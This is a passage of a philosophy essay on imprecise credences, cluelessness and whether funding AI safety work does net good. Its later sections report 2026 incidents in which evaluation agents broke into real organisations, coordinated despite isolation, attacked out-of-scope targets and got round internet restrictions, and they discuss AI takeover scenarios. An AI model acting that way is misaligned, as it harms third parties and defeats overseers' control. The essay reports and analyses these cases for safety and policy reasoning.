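A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her with something worse than she had at the start. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that preferences should be complete, meaning that for any two options a person should either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Maximality leaves preferences incomplete, as in the choice between the nets and the child's wish, where the nets' advantage was +11, +1 or −9 lives, depending on which of the three probability functions was used.

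Suppose she has promised her money to a better-run net programme, which saves one more life than the ordinary nets on every function. Its advantage over the wish is +12, +2 and −8. Somebody offers to let her fund the wish instead, and maximality permits the switch. They then offer to let her replace the wish with the ordinary nets, and maximality permits that too. After both switches, she saves one fewer life on every function than she would have with the better programme. If she had been indifferent between the ordinary nets and the wish, she would have preferred the better programme to the wish and refused the first switch.

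Gustafsson set out money pumps of this kind in 2022. The usual reply is that the donor can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may then move from the better nets to the wish, but she can't go on to the ordinary nets, because they are worse than the better nets she gave up. The pump fails because the wish is not worse than the better nets.

Ruling out this defence requires the principle that what a person may rationally choose at any stage depends only on the options still open to her. Philosophers dispute this principle, and Elga relied on a similar thought when he compared Sally's two situations. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences, such as preferring tea to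 coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea.

The principle should appeal to an impartial altruist, because the better net programme can't help anyone once she can no longer fund it. It's awkward for her to refuse the ordinary nets because of that programme. But no lives are lost if she follows the rule, and she can also avoid the loss by declining the first exchange. The remaining objection is that maximality by itself gives her no reason to follow the rule or to decline that exchange.

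### Opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare described a different puzzle in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose you have no preference between A and B, but you are not indifferent between them either. A+ and B+ are slightly improved versions of A and B, but the improvements are too small to give you a preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. You must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
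|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

Stochastic dominance gives a good argument for the sweetened gamble, which offers an even chance of A+ or B+, while the plain gamble offers an even chance of A or B. The principle requires you to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. But you know that you won't prefer the sweetened gamble's result once the coin has landed, because you will be comparing B+ with A if it lands heads, and A+ with B if it lands tails. So it can seem permissible to defer to your better-informed self and have no preference now.

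In *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related puzzle to argue against incomparable values. They suppose that an artist's life (a) and a banker's life (b) are incomparable, and that a slightly better version of the artist's life (a+) is also incomparable with the banker's. A coin flip will determine the lives of two people.

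| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | a | b |
| 1 | Second | b | a |
| 2 | First | a+ | b |
| 2 | Second | a+ | b |

In Lottery 1, each person has an even chance of becoming an artist or a banker. Lottery 2 is the same except that the artists would be slightly happier. Lottery 2 gives both people better prospects, so it seems better overall. But Lottery 1 is certain to produce one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 will produce either two slightly happier artists or two bankers, and neither outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than either outcome of Lottery 1. Judging Lottery 2 better therefore conflicts with Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

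In Hare's puzzle, the argument for having no preference compares only outcomes on the same side of the coin. Negative Dominance is harder to reject because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other, so it doesn't count against Hare's sweetened gamble, in which A+ is better than A. Tarsney and colleagues take the conflict as a reason to think that the two lives are comparable after all. They add that someone who still believes in incomparable values would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, though she would then also have to give up deferring to her better-informed self.

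Francis and Gustafsson argue that you can't reliably adopt an attitude now just because you know you will have it when you learn more. Suppose one gamble pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. You know that you will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but before the toss you should clearly be indifferent.

They suggest looking instead at the reasons behind the preferences. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer, which pays more, B is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling, and the improvement is an extra dollar of salary. Each gamble offers an even chance of either career, so fulfilment favours neither, while pay favours the sweetened one by a dollar. No consideration favours the plain gamble overall.

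One example against Negative Dominance is a choice between a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin flip between two other jobs. One of those pays $100,000 with 55 days, and the other pays $200,000 with 5 days. The flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holiday in proportion to their amount should prefer the first job. She might prefer it to the flip even if she would not prefer it to either of the other jobs on its own.

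Keeping Negative Dominance also has a drawback, because Lederman shows in separate work that it conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete. Independence is the standard axiom that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two a person prefers. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence.

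These arguments concern incomplete values, but a donor with imprecise credences may have complete values. She may be able to rank every possible history of the world without knowing how likely each one is. She can still face a similar puzzle. Suppose a coin will send her money to the nets on heads and to the wish on tails. A second arrangement sends it to the wish on heads and the nets on tails, and saves one extra life either way. Before the toss, the second arrangement is better by one life on every function, so maximality requires it. But if the coin lands heads, the advantage of the nets over the wish plus the extra life is +10, 0 or −10, depending on the function, so maximality would permit her to choose the nets instead. If it lands tails, maximality would permit her to choose the wish instead.

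This would count against maximality if deference were sound. But the donor can reasonably say that her later lack of preference doesn't show which arrangement has the better expected consequences now, and that the second arrangement has better ones on every function. Opaque sweetening therefore gives her less reason to adopt exact credences than Elga's bets do.

### Fragile credences

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) gives a different defence of exact credences. Lewis agrees with Greaves that assigning numbers to everything and moving on is too glib, but he thinks the mistake is moving on, not assigning the numbers.

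A credence is fragile if further thought or evidence would probably change it, and resilient if it would stay about the same. Lewis proposes that simple cluelessness is mainly resilient uncertainty. Nobody will discover which small movements of the hand prevent hurricanes, so studying the matter is pointless. In complex cases, people's credences are fragile, and people have a reasonable chance of improving them. Someone who spent a week studying whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future would probably change her estimate, even if she remained almost as uncertain.

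The bednet figures show what difference fragility makes. At w = 0.5, the expected value of saving a child is +10 healthy years. Suppose a year of research would move w to 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. The expected value would then be +150 or −130, and the donor would buy the nets only in the first case. If she does the research before deciding, she can expect

0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 0 = 75,

compared with 10 if she buys now. Leaving aside the cost of the research and the delay, it is worth 65 healthy years for each child she could save. But suppose w is resilient and a year of research would move it only to 0.49 or 0.51. The expected value would be +17 or +3, she would buy the nets in either case, and the research would be worth nothing to her.

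If she has to decide today, fragility makes no difference, since the expected value of the nets is +10 in both cases. Lewis writes that if he were forced to choose between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, he shouldn't flip a coin. He believes the first does more good in total, though he admits this belief depends much less on bednet trials than on poorly educated guesses about the long-term benefits of lower child mortality. He also thinks effective altruists have probably spent too much effort refining estimates of lives saved and too little on the larger questions.

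This is good advice about research, but it doesn't cover every case of complex cluelessness, because the considerations on each side can be both quite different in kind and impossible to investigate further. If a question proves hopeless, Lewis would be roughly indifferent about it, as he is about hurricanes. That doesn't seem to follow. The donor is justified in ending her research on a hopeless question, but she still lacks the matching stories that made remote effects cancel out in simple cases. With w at ½, the further effects of saving a child had an expected value of −50, and that value would be the same if she knew that no one would ever learn more.

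Lewis also assumes that the donor has a best guess to start with, and that it is worth something. His evidence is his own forecasting record. In December 2017, for example, he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before January 2019, though he knew almost nothing about politics in most of the 27 countries. No country did. Forecasters measure such guesses with the Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.5. Lewis's referendum forecast scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Across all his forecasts, on subjects he says he knew very little about, he scored about 0.23. The median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions, so both did better than chance. Lewis argues that someone with a wide enough range of credences could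 not have said whether to accept even odds on the referendum, and so would have missed an easy gain.

Forecasters can often start from known frequencies, such as how rarely countries schedule referendums of this kind, but nobody has comparable figures for the long-run effects of charity. Lewis answers that ordinary forecasters also have to make judgements that known frequencies don't settle. In early 2019, they could look up how quickly White House staff leave their jobs. But if the press then reported that the chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, was in trouble, they would have had no figures to tell them whether to raise the chance of his departure from 10 per cent to 11 or to 67.

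This is evidence that people can get useful numbers out of a confusing mixture of considerations. But the skill may not carry over from questions about the next year to questions about the next thousand years, where outcomes that nobody has thought of could make predictions systematically wrong. Phil Trammell, whom Lewis quotes, suggests that people's guesses are no better than random until they have thought for some period, which could be as short as thousandths of a second or as long as thousands of years. Lewis thinks the evidence from forecasting suggests that the period is on the shorter side.

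Even a slight advantage over chance would be enough. If the donor's guess about the direction of an effect worth 300 healthy years is right 51 per cent of the time, acting on it gains

0.51 × 300 − 0.49 × 300 = 6 healthy years

on average. If it is right exactly half the time, she gains nothing. She will never find out which is true of her.

### Whether a single number is arbitrary

The main objection to exact credences is that nothing justifies choosing one number over another close to it. Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, held that an exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the available evidence.

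The exact credence rarely matters for a bet on the weather, but it can matter a lot for a donor whose considerations are nearly balanced. In the bednet example, the break-even value of w is 360/700, or about 0.514. No study of population could distinguish between credences of 0.51 and 0.52, yet the donor should buy the nets at 0.51, where the expected value is +3, and not at 0.52, where it is −4.

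Defenders of exact credences reply that the edges of a representor are arbitrary. If w ranges from 0.40 to 0.51, the expected value of the nets ranges from +80 down to +3, and maximality requires the donor to buy them. If w ranges from 0.40 to 0.52, the lowest value is −4 and she may keep her money. Lewis points out that she can't tell by introspection which set is hers. It is also unclear how a set should respond to new evidence. Lewis can imagine a set whose members would all favour the Against Malaria Foundation after a month of thought, and another whose members would still be divided after centuries of work. Mogensen's appeal to intuition doesn't settle which of these a rational donor has.

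Lewis thinks the problem is much worse for sets, because one extreme function can change the verdict. Suppose 99 functions each give the nets an expected value of +20, and the donor adds a hundredth that gives them −80. The average expected value falls only from +20 to +19, but under maximality she no longer has to buy the nets.

An average needs weights, however, and a defender of imprecise credences will say that the evidence doesn't support any particular weights. Lewis replies that people usually have some sense of which functions are more reasonable. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7, and still find one of these more plausible. This is surely right about rain, but many people may have no such sense about whether a larger population will make extinction more likely, and it isn't obvious that those who do are right to trust it.

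The donor can't easily find a compromise either. Mogensen suggested that functions might belong to a representor to different degrees, but Lewis notes that the donor could then average the functions using those degrees as weights, which would bring back the single estimate. Elga considers a rule that treats a range as if it were its midpoint. Under this rule, someone whose credence in H ran from 0.1 to 0.8 would pay exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. But evidence that doesn't justify a credence of exactly 0.45 doesn't justify that exact price either.

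Both views involve arbitrary choices, but with different effects. A tiny change in an exact credence can turn a duty to buy the nets into a duty not to buy them, whereas a tiny change in a reasonably wide set of credences can turn a duty into a permission but not into the opposite duty. This is a modest advantage for sets, although they will more often leave the donor with no guidance at all.

Carr responds to the charge differently, arguing that when it is indeterminate what the evidence supports, the requirements on credences are indeterminate too, and that this is compatible with rational credences always being exact. On this view, the donor who settles on 0.51 may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to do so. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that anyone who judges credences purely by their accuracy must, given some plausible assumptions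 about how to measure it, deny that evidence can ever require imprecise credences. If Schoenfield is right, a donor with that view of rationality breaks no rule by choosing a number, though she still has to decide which one.

### What each side must accept

A defender of exact credences has to accept that the AI safety donor's decision may depend on a difference in credence that she can't justify. If the stakes in her original calculation were a million times larger, a credence of 0.55 that the project will turn out well would give an expected value of +10 million, and a credence of 0.54 would give −12 million. On the same evidence, she would have an enormous reason either to fund the project or not to fund it. Suppose two equally informed and equally altruistic donors hold these two credences. If the evidence permits both, the donors ought to do opposite things; otherwise, at least one of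 them is making a mistake that neither can detect.

A defender of imprecise credences who uses maximality must either let past refusals affect what is rational now or allow that a rational person may pass up a guaranteed gain. She must also accept that one probability function in the set can release a donor from what would otherwise be a duty, and that years of good research might not restore that duty. If the donor asks whether to fund the project or keep her money, the only answer may be that either is permissible.

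One objection to the second position is that it leads to conclusions hardly anyone believes. The EA Forum essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* likens worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world. A fallibilist keeps beliefs that she can't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction, while admitting that she might be wrong. This is reasonable for someone already confident that saving children does more good than granting wishes. It helps less with the AI safety grant, because the donor has no similar confidence about whether it would do more good than harm. Whichever view of credences she takes, she needs evidence about AI safety work itself that puts the chance of a good outcome well above the break-even point.

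## Whether AI safety work escapes the problem

The long-run effects of bednets are hard to judge partly because they aren't why anyone buys nets. Donors want to protect children from malaria, and any effects on population and politics over later centuries are incidental. People who fund AI safety work are aiming at the long run, because they want to lower the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. If their projects can be expected to lower it even slightly, these donors, unlike bednet donors, know whether their giving does more good than harm overall.

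Greaves (2020) tentatively recommended this way out in *Evidence, cluelessness and the long term*, a talk at a student conference on effective altruism. She set out five possible responses to cluelessness:

1. Make cost-effectiveness analysis more sophisticated. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell judged the Against Malaria Foundation almost entirely by the deaths it averted among children under five. By 2020 GiveWell also counted non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, lost immunity and growing resistance to insecticide among mosquitoes. Greaves applauds this, but it leaves out the effects on later generations, where she thinks most of the expected value lies.
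2. Give up the effective altruist enterprise. Someone who no longer knows whether her donations do good may prefer to pay off her mortgage. Greaves herself once gave only £10 or £20 a month because she doubted that aid worked. She understands the reaction but hopes it is wrong.
3. Make bolder estimates. The donor guesses the sign and size of every important effect until the end of time, and acts on the total. Greaves would feel uneasy spending a fifth of her salary on raising the population when she could just as well have guessed that a larger population is bad. If another donor did guess that, the two would be paying to cancel each other out.
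4. Ignore whatever nobody can estimate. Greaves likens this to searching under a lamppost because it is too dark to see anywhere else. She finds it tempting but doesn't think it is right.
5. "Go longtermist". The donor looks for projects that aim directly at the far future, such as preventing human extinction or improving political institutions that will last for a very long time.

Greaves is most inclined to respond to cluelessness by going longtermist, although people usually think cluelessness counts against longtermism, since nobody can run a trial that lasts a thousand years. She reasons that if most of the value of bednets lies in far-future effects of unknown sign, a donor who cares about such effects should look for acts whose far-future effects the donor has at least some clue about.

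This is a good reason to look, but the donor will still have to make bold estimates about whatever she finds, including whether a given AI safety project makes a catastrophe less likely. Other altruists may judge differently. One could fund safety research while another campaigned against it, arguing that it speeds up AI, and their efforts would cancel out as those of the two population donors did.

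### The estimate for AI

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) develops this suggestion into a detailed argument. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad published a later version in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The 2021 version starts from the natural worry that an act's expected effects may shrink so quickly over time that the near-term ones matter most. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this doesn't happen when an act changes the relative odds of persistent states, which are conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them.

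Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. A world controlled by a superintelligent AI may be another, since software doesn't age and can copy itself indefinitely. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. An AI system might seize power because that helps it achieve its goals, or an authoritarian leader might use AI to conquer the world and then hand control to a system that shares his ideology. If safety work makes a better persistent state more likely, its expected benefit lasts as long as that state does.

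They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much good AI safety work does. Expert estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence tended to fall between 1 and 10 per cent, so they think even a very cautious person should give it at least 0.1 per cent over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. That gives

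0.1% × 1% = 0.001%,

or a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk. If the future will hold 10^14 lives, the lowest of their three figures, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. They put the near-term benefit of spending $100 on bednets at 0.025 lives.

The gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the numbers were wrong by a factor of a thousand, but it depends on the money lowering the risk. If the money instead raised the risk by 1 in 100,000, the same arithmetic would make spending it as bad as causing 100 deaths for every $100.

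### Replies to the charge of cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill answer several versions of the objection that donors are clueless about the far future. They set aside one version, the worry about who happens to be born, as simple cluelessness. They add that funding AI safety is different because it may have its intended effect, and that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

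Another objection is that their probabilities are arbitrary. They have some sympathy with this, but think the credences needed to defeat their argument are unreasonable. Suppose there will be only 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion prevents 0.001 per cent of such catastrophes. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets would save. They think nobody should be that pessimistic about all three numbers at once.

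They give defenders of imprecise credences nearly the same answer. They think no reasonable representor even contains a probability function on which $100 of AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives, though they find this less clear than the claim about exact credences.

Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, might also favour bednets, since researchers have measured what nets do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should mind uncertainty about how the world will go, not about her own contribution. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, and you will get $100 if the ball drawn is red. Someone offers you a bet that pays $100 on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from a second urn with 50 balls of each colour. Betting on the same draw guarantees you $100 in total, although you don't know the chance that the bet itself will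 win. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics, for example, makes humanity's prospects more ambiguous.

These replies are stronger against someone who thinks that safety work may achieve very little than against someone who thinks that it may do harm. On a function where $100 saves 0.001 lives, the work still does some good. Mogensen's argument about bednets depended on functions on which the nets did harm, and the equivalent argument about AI would need functions on which safety work does harm.

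The remark about counterproductivity addresses harm, but it isn't enough because, as with bednets, the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. A project that is more likely to help than to hurt can still be bad in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures.

### Weak evidence of success

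Mogensen thinks nobody has good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risks, including those from AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and he doesn't expect such evidence to appear. People hardly imagined that they could deliberately shape the future of civilisation before Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Godwin, and the results take longer to unfold than anyone can observe. Donors must therefore rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record on questions where researchers can check them.

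A reader commenting on Greaves's talk compares longtermist projects to PlayPumps, roundabouts that pump water when children play on them. Donors spent millions of dollars installing thousands of them in Africa, but they were worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People found this out because they could measure how the pumps performed. The reader says they often can't tell longtermist projects apart from PlayPumps, because nobody gets the feedback that would show which projects are good and which are harmful.

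Lack of evidence that a project works isn't evidence that it does harm. If an AI safety project could do no harm, it would be no worse for the world than keeping her money under any probability function in the donor's representor, and a small chance of success would count in its favour. So whether AI safety work escapes the problem depends largely on how it might raise the risk. Bostrom tentatively favoured faster safety research and a later arrival of AI, but a project that speeds up safety research could also speed up AI.

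### Safety research that makes AI more useful

The donor worried from the start that safety research would make AI easier to sell and so bring dangerous systems sooner. The longest-running dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better. They train a scoring model to predict these judgements and then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores.

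Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) presented an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to let people train systems for goals that are hard to write down, and they used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and a rush of investment followed.

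Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies could have got most of the commercial benefit by simpler means, such as training models to imitate good answers. He also thought that holding back a technique like RLHF leads people to underestimate what AI can do, so that progress is slower at first but more abrupt later. And he believed researchers had to get RLHF working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a system on tasks people can't evaluate. Some readers objected that ChatGPT had drawn a lot of money and talent into AI and that RLHF was partly to blame.

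Christiano and his critics disagree mainly about how long the industry would have taken to produce something like ChatGPT without RLHF. Christiano is probably right if it would have taken a few more months, but the critics have a strong case if it would have taken two more years, since the field might have used that time to get into a much better position. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and people who know the history well still disagree about it.

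*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives some support to the view that developers don't depend on alignment research for progress. DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, without human preferences, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. If developers can get gains like this from automatic checks, a better way of learning from human preferences will probably affect the overall pace of AI progress less. A critic could reply that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first made reinforcement learning a standard part of training language models.

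Events in 2026, however, suggest that safety work can speed up AI development. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. A technique that fixed this fault would have brought a more powerful model to market sooner. The need for supervision is also slowing research on AI itself. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), people still had to intervene in many of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Agents that needed less supervision would speed up that research.

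If a safety technique ends the delay by removing the dangerous fault, the delay has achieved what everyone wanted from it. But the technique may remove only the mistakes that testers notice, leaving a more capable system with the same underlying problem. The donor can at least ask researchers which of these their project is likely to do. They may not know, but she would learn more from their answer than from the general claim that safety research helps or that it speeds things up.

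### Tests that do real damage

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. To find out whether it can break into computer networks, they give it tools and a target and let it try. If they have not properly isolated the test, the model may attack somebody's real network.

This happened several times in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that many had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

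At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

This is the best evidence that safety work can backfire. The companies responsible admitted what had happened, outsiders investigated one of the incidents, and it is clear that the victims would not have suffered these attacks without the tests. But the known damage was small compared with the catastrophes that such tests are meant to help prevent.

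The main reply is that the developers learned about the behaviour when they could respond to it. The same agents might have behaved the same way after release, with far more people using them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Testers can also get a warning without using real targets. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In some runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, and it did this more often than an earlier OpenAI model. The tests took place in a simulation, so no one outside was affected.

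The intrusions are therefore a reason to isolate tests better, which a donor could fund. The long-run effect of the intrusions is harder to judge. They frightened people, and Bostrom had pointed out that a small disaster might lead people to build safeguards against a large one. They also led to calls to slow development, and it is not obvious that a slowdown would be safe.

### Pauses and the developers who continue

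A pause gives researchers more time, but it also gives rivals time to catch up. A careful developer that is six months ahead can stop for three months and still be first. If it stops for nine months, a less careful developer may build the most dangerous systems first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance if the careful developer gets there first and a 15 per cent chance if its rival does, and that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk is

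0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15% = 11.5%.

A pause lets the careful developer reduce its own risk to 8 per cent. If the pause also raises the rival's chance of being first to 45 per cent, the overall risk falls to 11.15 per cent. If it raises the rival's chance to 60 per cent, the overall risk rises to 12.2 per cent. The break-even point is 50 per cent, and nobody can forecast a race between companies well enough to say whether a particular pause would leave the rival's chance above or below that.

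Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 in line with this argument. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This shows that a company known for caution takes the danger of falling behind seriously, or at least finds it a convenient reason to continue development. Since a pause would also have cost Anthropic money, its decision is only weak evidence that unilateral pauses increase the overall risk.

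A few months later, OpenAI did pause after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models then available. So a leading developer can pause briefly without losing its position, though it might lose it by pausing for a year.

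On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Later that month, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause further training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

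Others were less willing. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the American president was opposed.

The argument about rivals applies to anyone who pauses alone. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, but developers outside the agreement would gain on them all. A donor who funds a campaign for a pause therefore needs to judge who would join the pause and how anyone would verify it. By September 2026, two of the leading companies had promised to let evaluators in, but neither promise limited the speed of development. Campaigning now might still make a binding agreement more likely later, or it might persuade only the careful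 developers to stop.

### Survival into a bad future

Even work that prevents a catastrophe could be harmful if the future it saves is bad. Estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk usually assume that future lives will be good on average. If those lives contained more suffering than happiness, a reduction in that risk would do harm in proportion to its size.

Forethought's *Better Futures* makes a milder version of this point with illustrative numbers. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and would then achieve only a tenth of the value it could have, making survival certain would gain 2 per cent of the best possible value (0.2 × 10). Leaving the chance of survival at 80 per cent but making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent (0.8 × 90), or 36 times as much. On these figures, survival is still good, but much less important than people who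 work on extinction tend to assume.

People also disagree about whether it would be bad if future people never existed. On person-affecting views, extinction is not in itself worse for anyone, because the people who would have lived don't exist to lose out. The reader who compared longtermist projects to PlayPumps holds an asymmetric view of population ethics, and suggests this may be partly why many of those projects don't look clearly good. More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

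Greaves and MacAskill have a good reply in the case of AI. In the takeover scenarios that worry them, civilisation doesn't end. An AI system that wanted to build the grandest possible temples, for instance, would want more resources, so it might settle the stars with a huge workforce of other AI systems, whose lives could go well or badly. An authoritarian ruler might also want a large number of human followers. There will be a large population whether or not the safety work succeeds, and the work is meant to improve those lives, which even someone who expects the future to be worse than nothing can want.

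But this reply only helps if the safety work makes the lasting civilisation better. The donor's project is supposed to make AI systems follow their developers' instructions more reliably. That should make a system less likely to take power for itself, but it would also be useful to an authoritarian leader. Greaves and MacAskill imagine such a leader using an AI police force and an AI army to make rebellion impossible, and he could rely on them only if they obeyed him. Making AI systems more obedient could therefore lower the risk of one of their two scenarios while raising the risk of the other.

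Policy work that limits what any one person can order an AI system to do might offset this, and so might research on systems that refuse to help anyone seize power. What we can say about this danger is mostly theoretical, since nobody has yet tried to run a country with an obedient AI army. That lack of precedent doesn't show the danger is small, and if it became real, it would probably be too late to change course.

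### A grant with three probability functions

Suppose a donor has $30 million to spend on alignment research. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, this would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 in ten million. She thinks that figure is reasonable, but she has also read about the ways in which such work could backfire. Her representor contains three functions. On the first, the research works as intended. On the second, the good and bad effects cancel out. On the third, the research mainly speeds up dangerous systems, and the risk rises by as much as it falls on the first. If the future will hold 10^16 lives, a change of 3 in ten million is worth

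3 × 10^-7 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^9,

or 3 billion lives.

| | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in risk | 3 in ten million lower | None | 3 in ten million higher |
| Expected lives, compared with keeping the money | +3 billion | 0 | −3 billion |

The third function isn't far-fetched. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point. The grant would then raise the risk by 3 in ten million if it brought dangerous AI forward by about 16 minutes. Historians of RLHF couldn't tell whether a project had moved the date by 16 minutes, and the donor would have to judge this in advance.

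Maximality permits her to fund the research or keep her money, because neither is better on every function. Maximality doesn't weight the functions, so it doesn't matter which one she finds most plausible.

A donor who acts on a single best estimate needs weights. If she gives the three functions 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the expected value of the grant is

0.4 × 3 billion + 0.3 × 0 − 0.3 × 3 billion = +300 million lives,

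and she must fund it. If she gives them 30, 30 and 40 per cent, it is

0.3 × 3 billion + 0.3 × 0 − 0.4 × 3 billion = −300 million lives,

and she must not. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first function to the third turns one of the best things she could do with her money into one of the worst.

The two approaches also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the donor finds a team whose work has little commercial value, and this lowers the possible harm on the third function from 3 in ten million to 2 in ten million, without changing the benefit on the first. With weights of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, her best estimate rises to 900 million − 800 million = +100 million lives, so she should now fund the research. Under maximality she may still do either, because she would have to fund the research only if the grant did at least some good on all three functions.

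For this reason, the choice of project matters more than the choice of cause. Building better simulations for dangerous tests gives customers little reason to buy more AI, and it directly addresses a kind of harm that has already occurred. A technique that lets agents work longer without supervision is much more likely to speed up the arrival of powerful systems. Neither approach to credences justifies treating donations to the two projects alike just because both count as AI safety.

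The donor who relies on a best estimate also has to accept that her $30 million will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* presents this as one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people sensibly wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride. The donor's chance of making a difference, 3 in ten million, is smaller, though not by much, and they suspect that intuitions about such small probabilities are unreliable anyway.

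That defence helps only when the donor knows she is putting the helmet on, not taking it off. Her three functions also cover only the ways of backfiring that people have identified, and she has no figure for the rest.

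## Unawareness: the argument from considerations nobody has thought of

The donor with three probability functions had at least thought of the ways her grant might go wrong. A danger that has never occurred to her is harder to deal with, because she can't give it any probability. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, defines it as being unable to entertain certain propositions, and hence unable to believe them.

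Someone who is merely uncertain has thought of all the possibilities but doesn't know which is true. She can divide her confidence among them so that the shares add up to 1, and adjust the shares as she learns more. Someone who is unaware hasn't thought of some of the possibilities. A surgeon in 1800 could weigh the pain of an operation against the chance of a cure. But if he had never thought of germs, he could not weigh the risk of carrying them from one patient to the next, or even consider it small.

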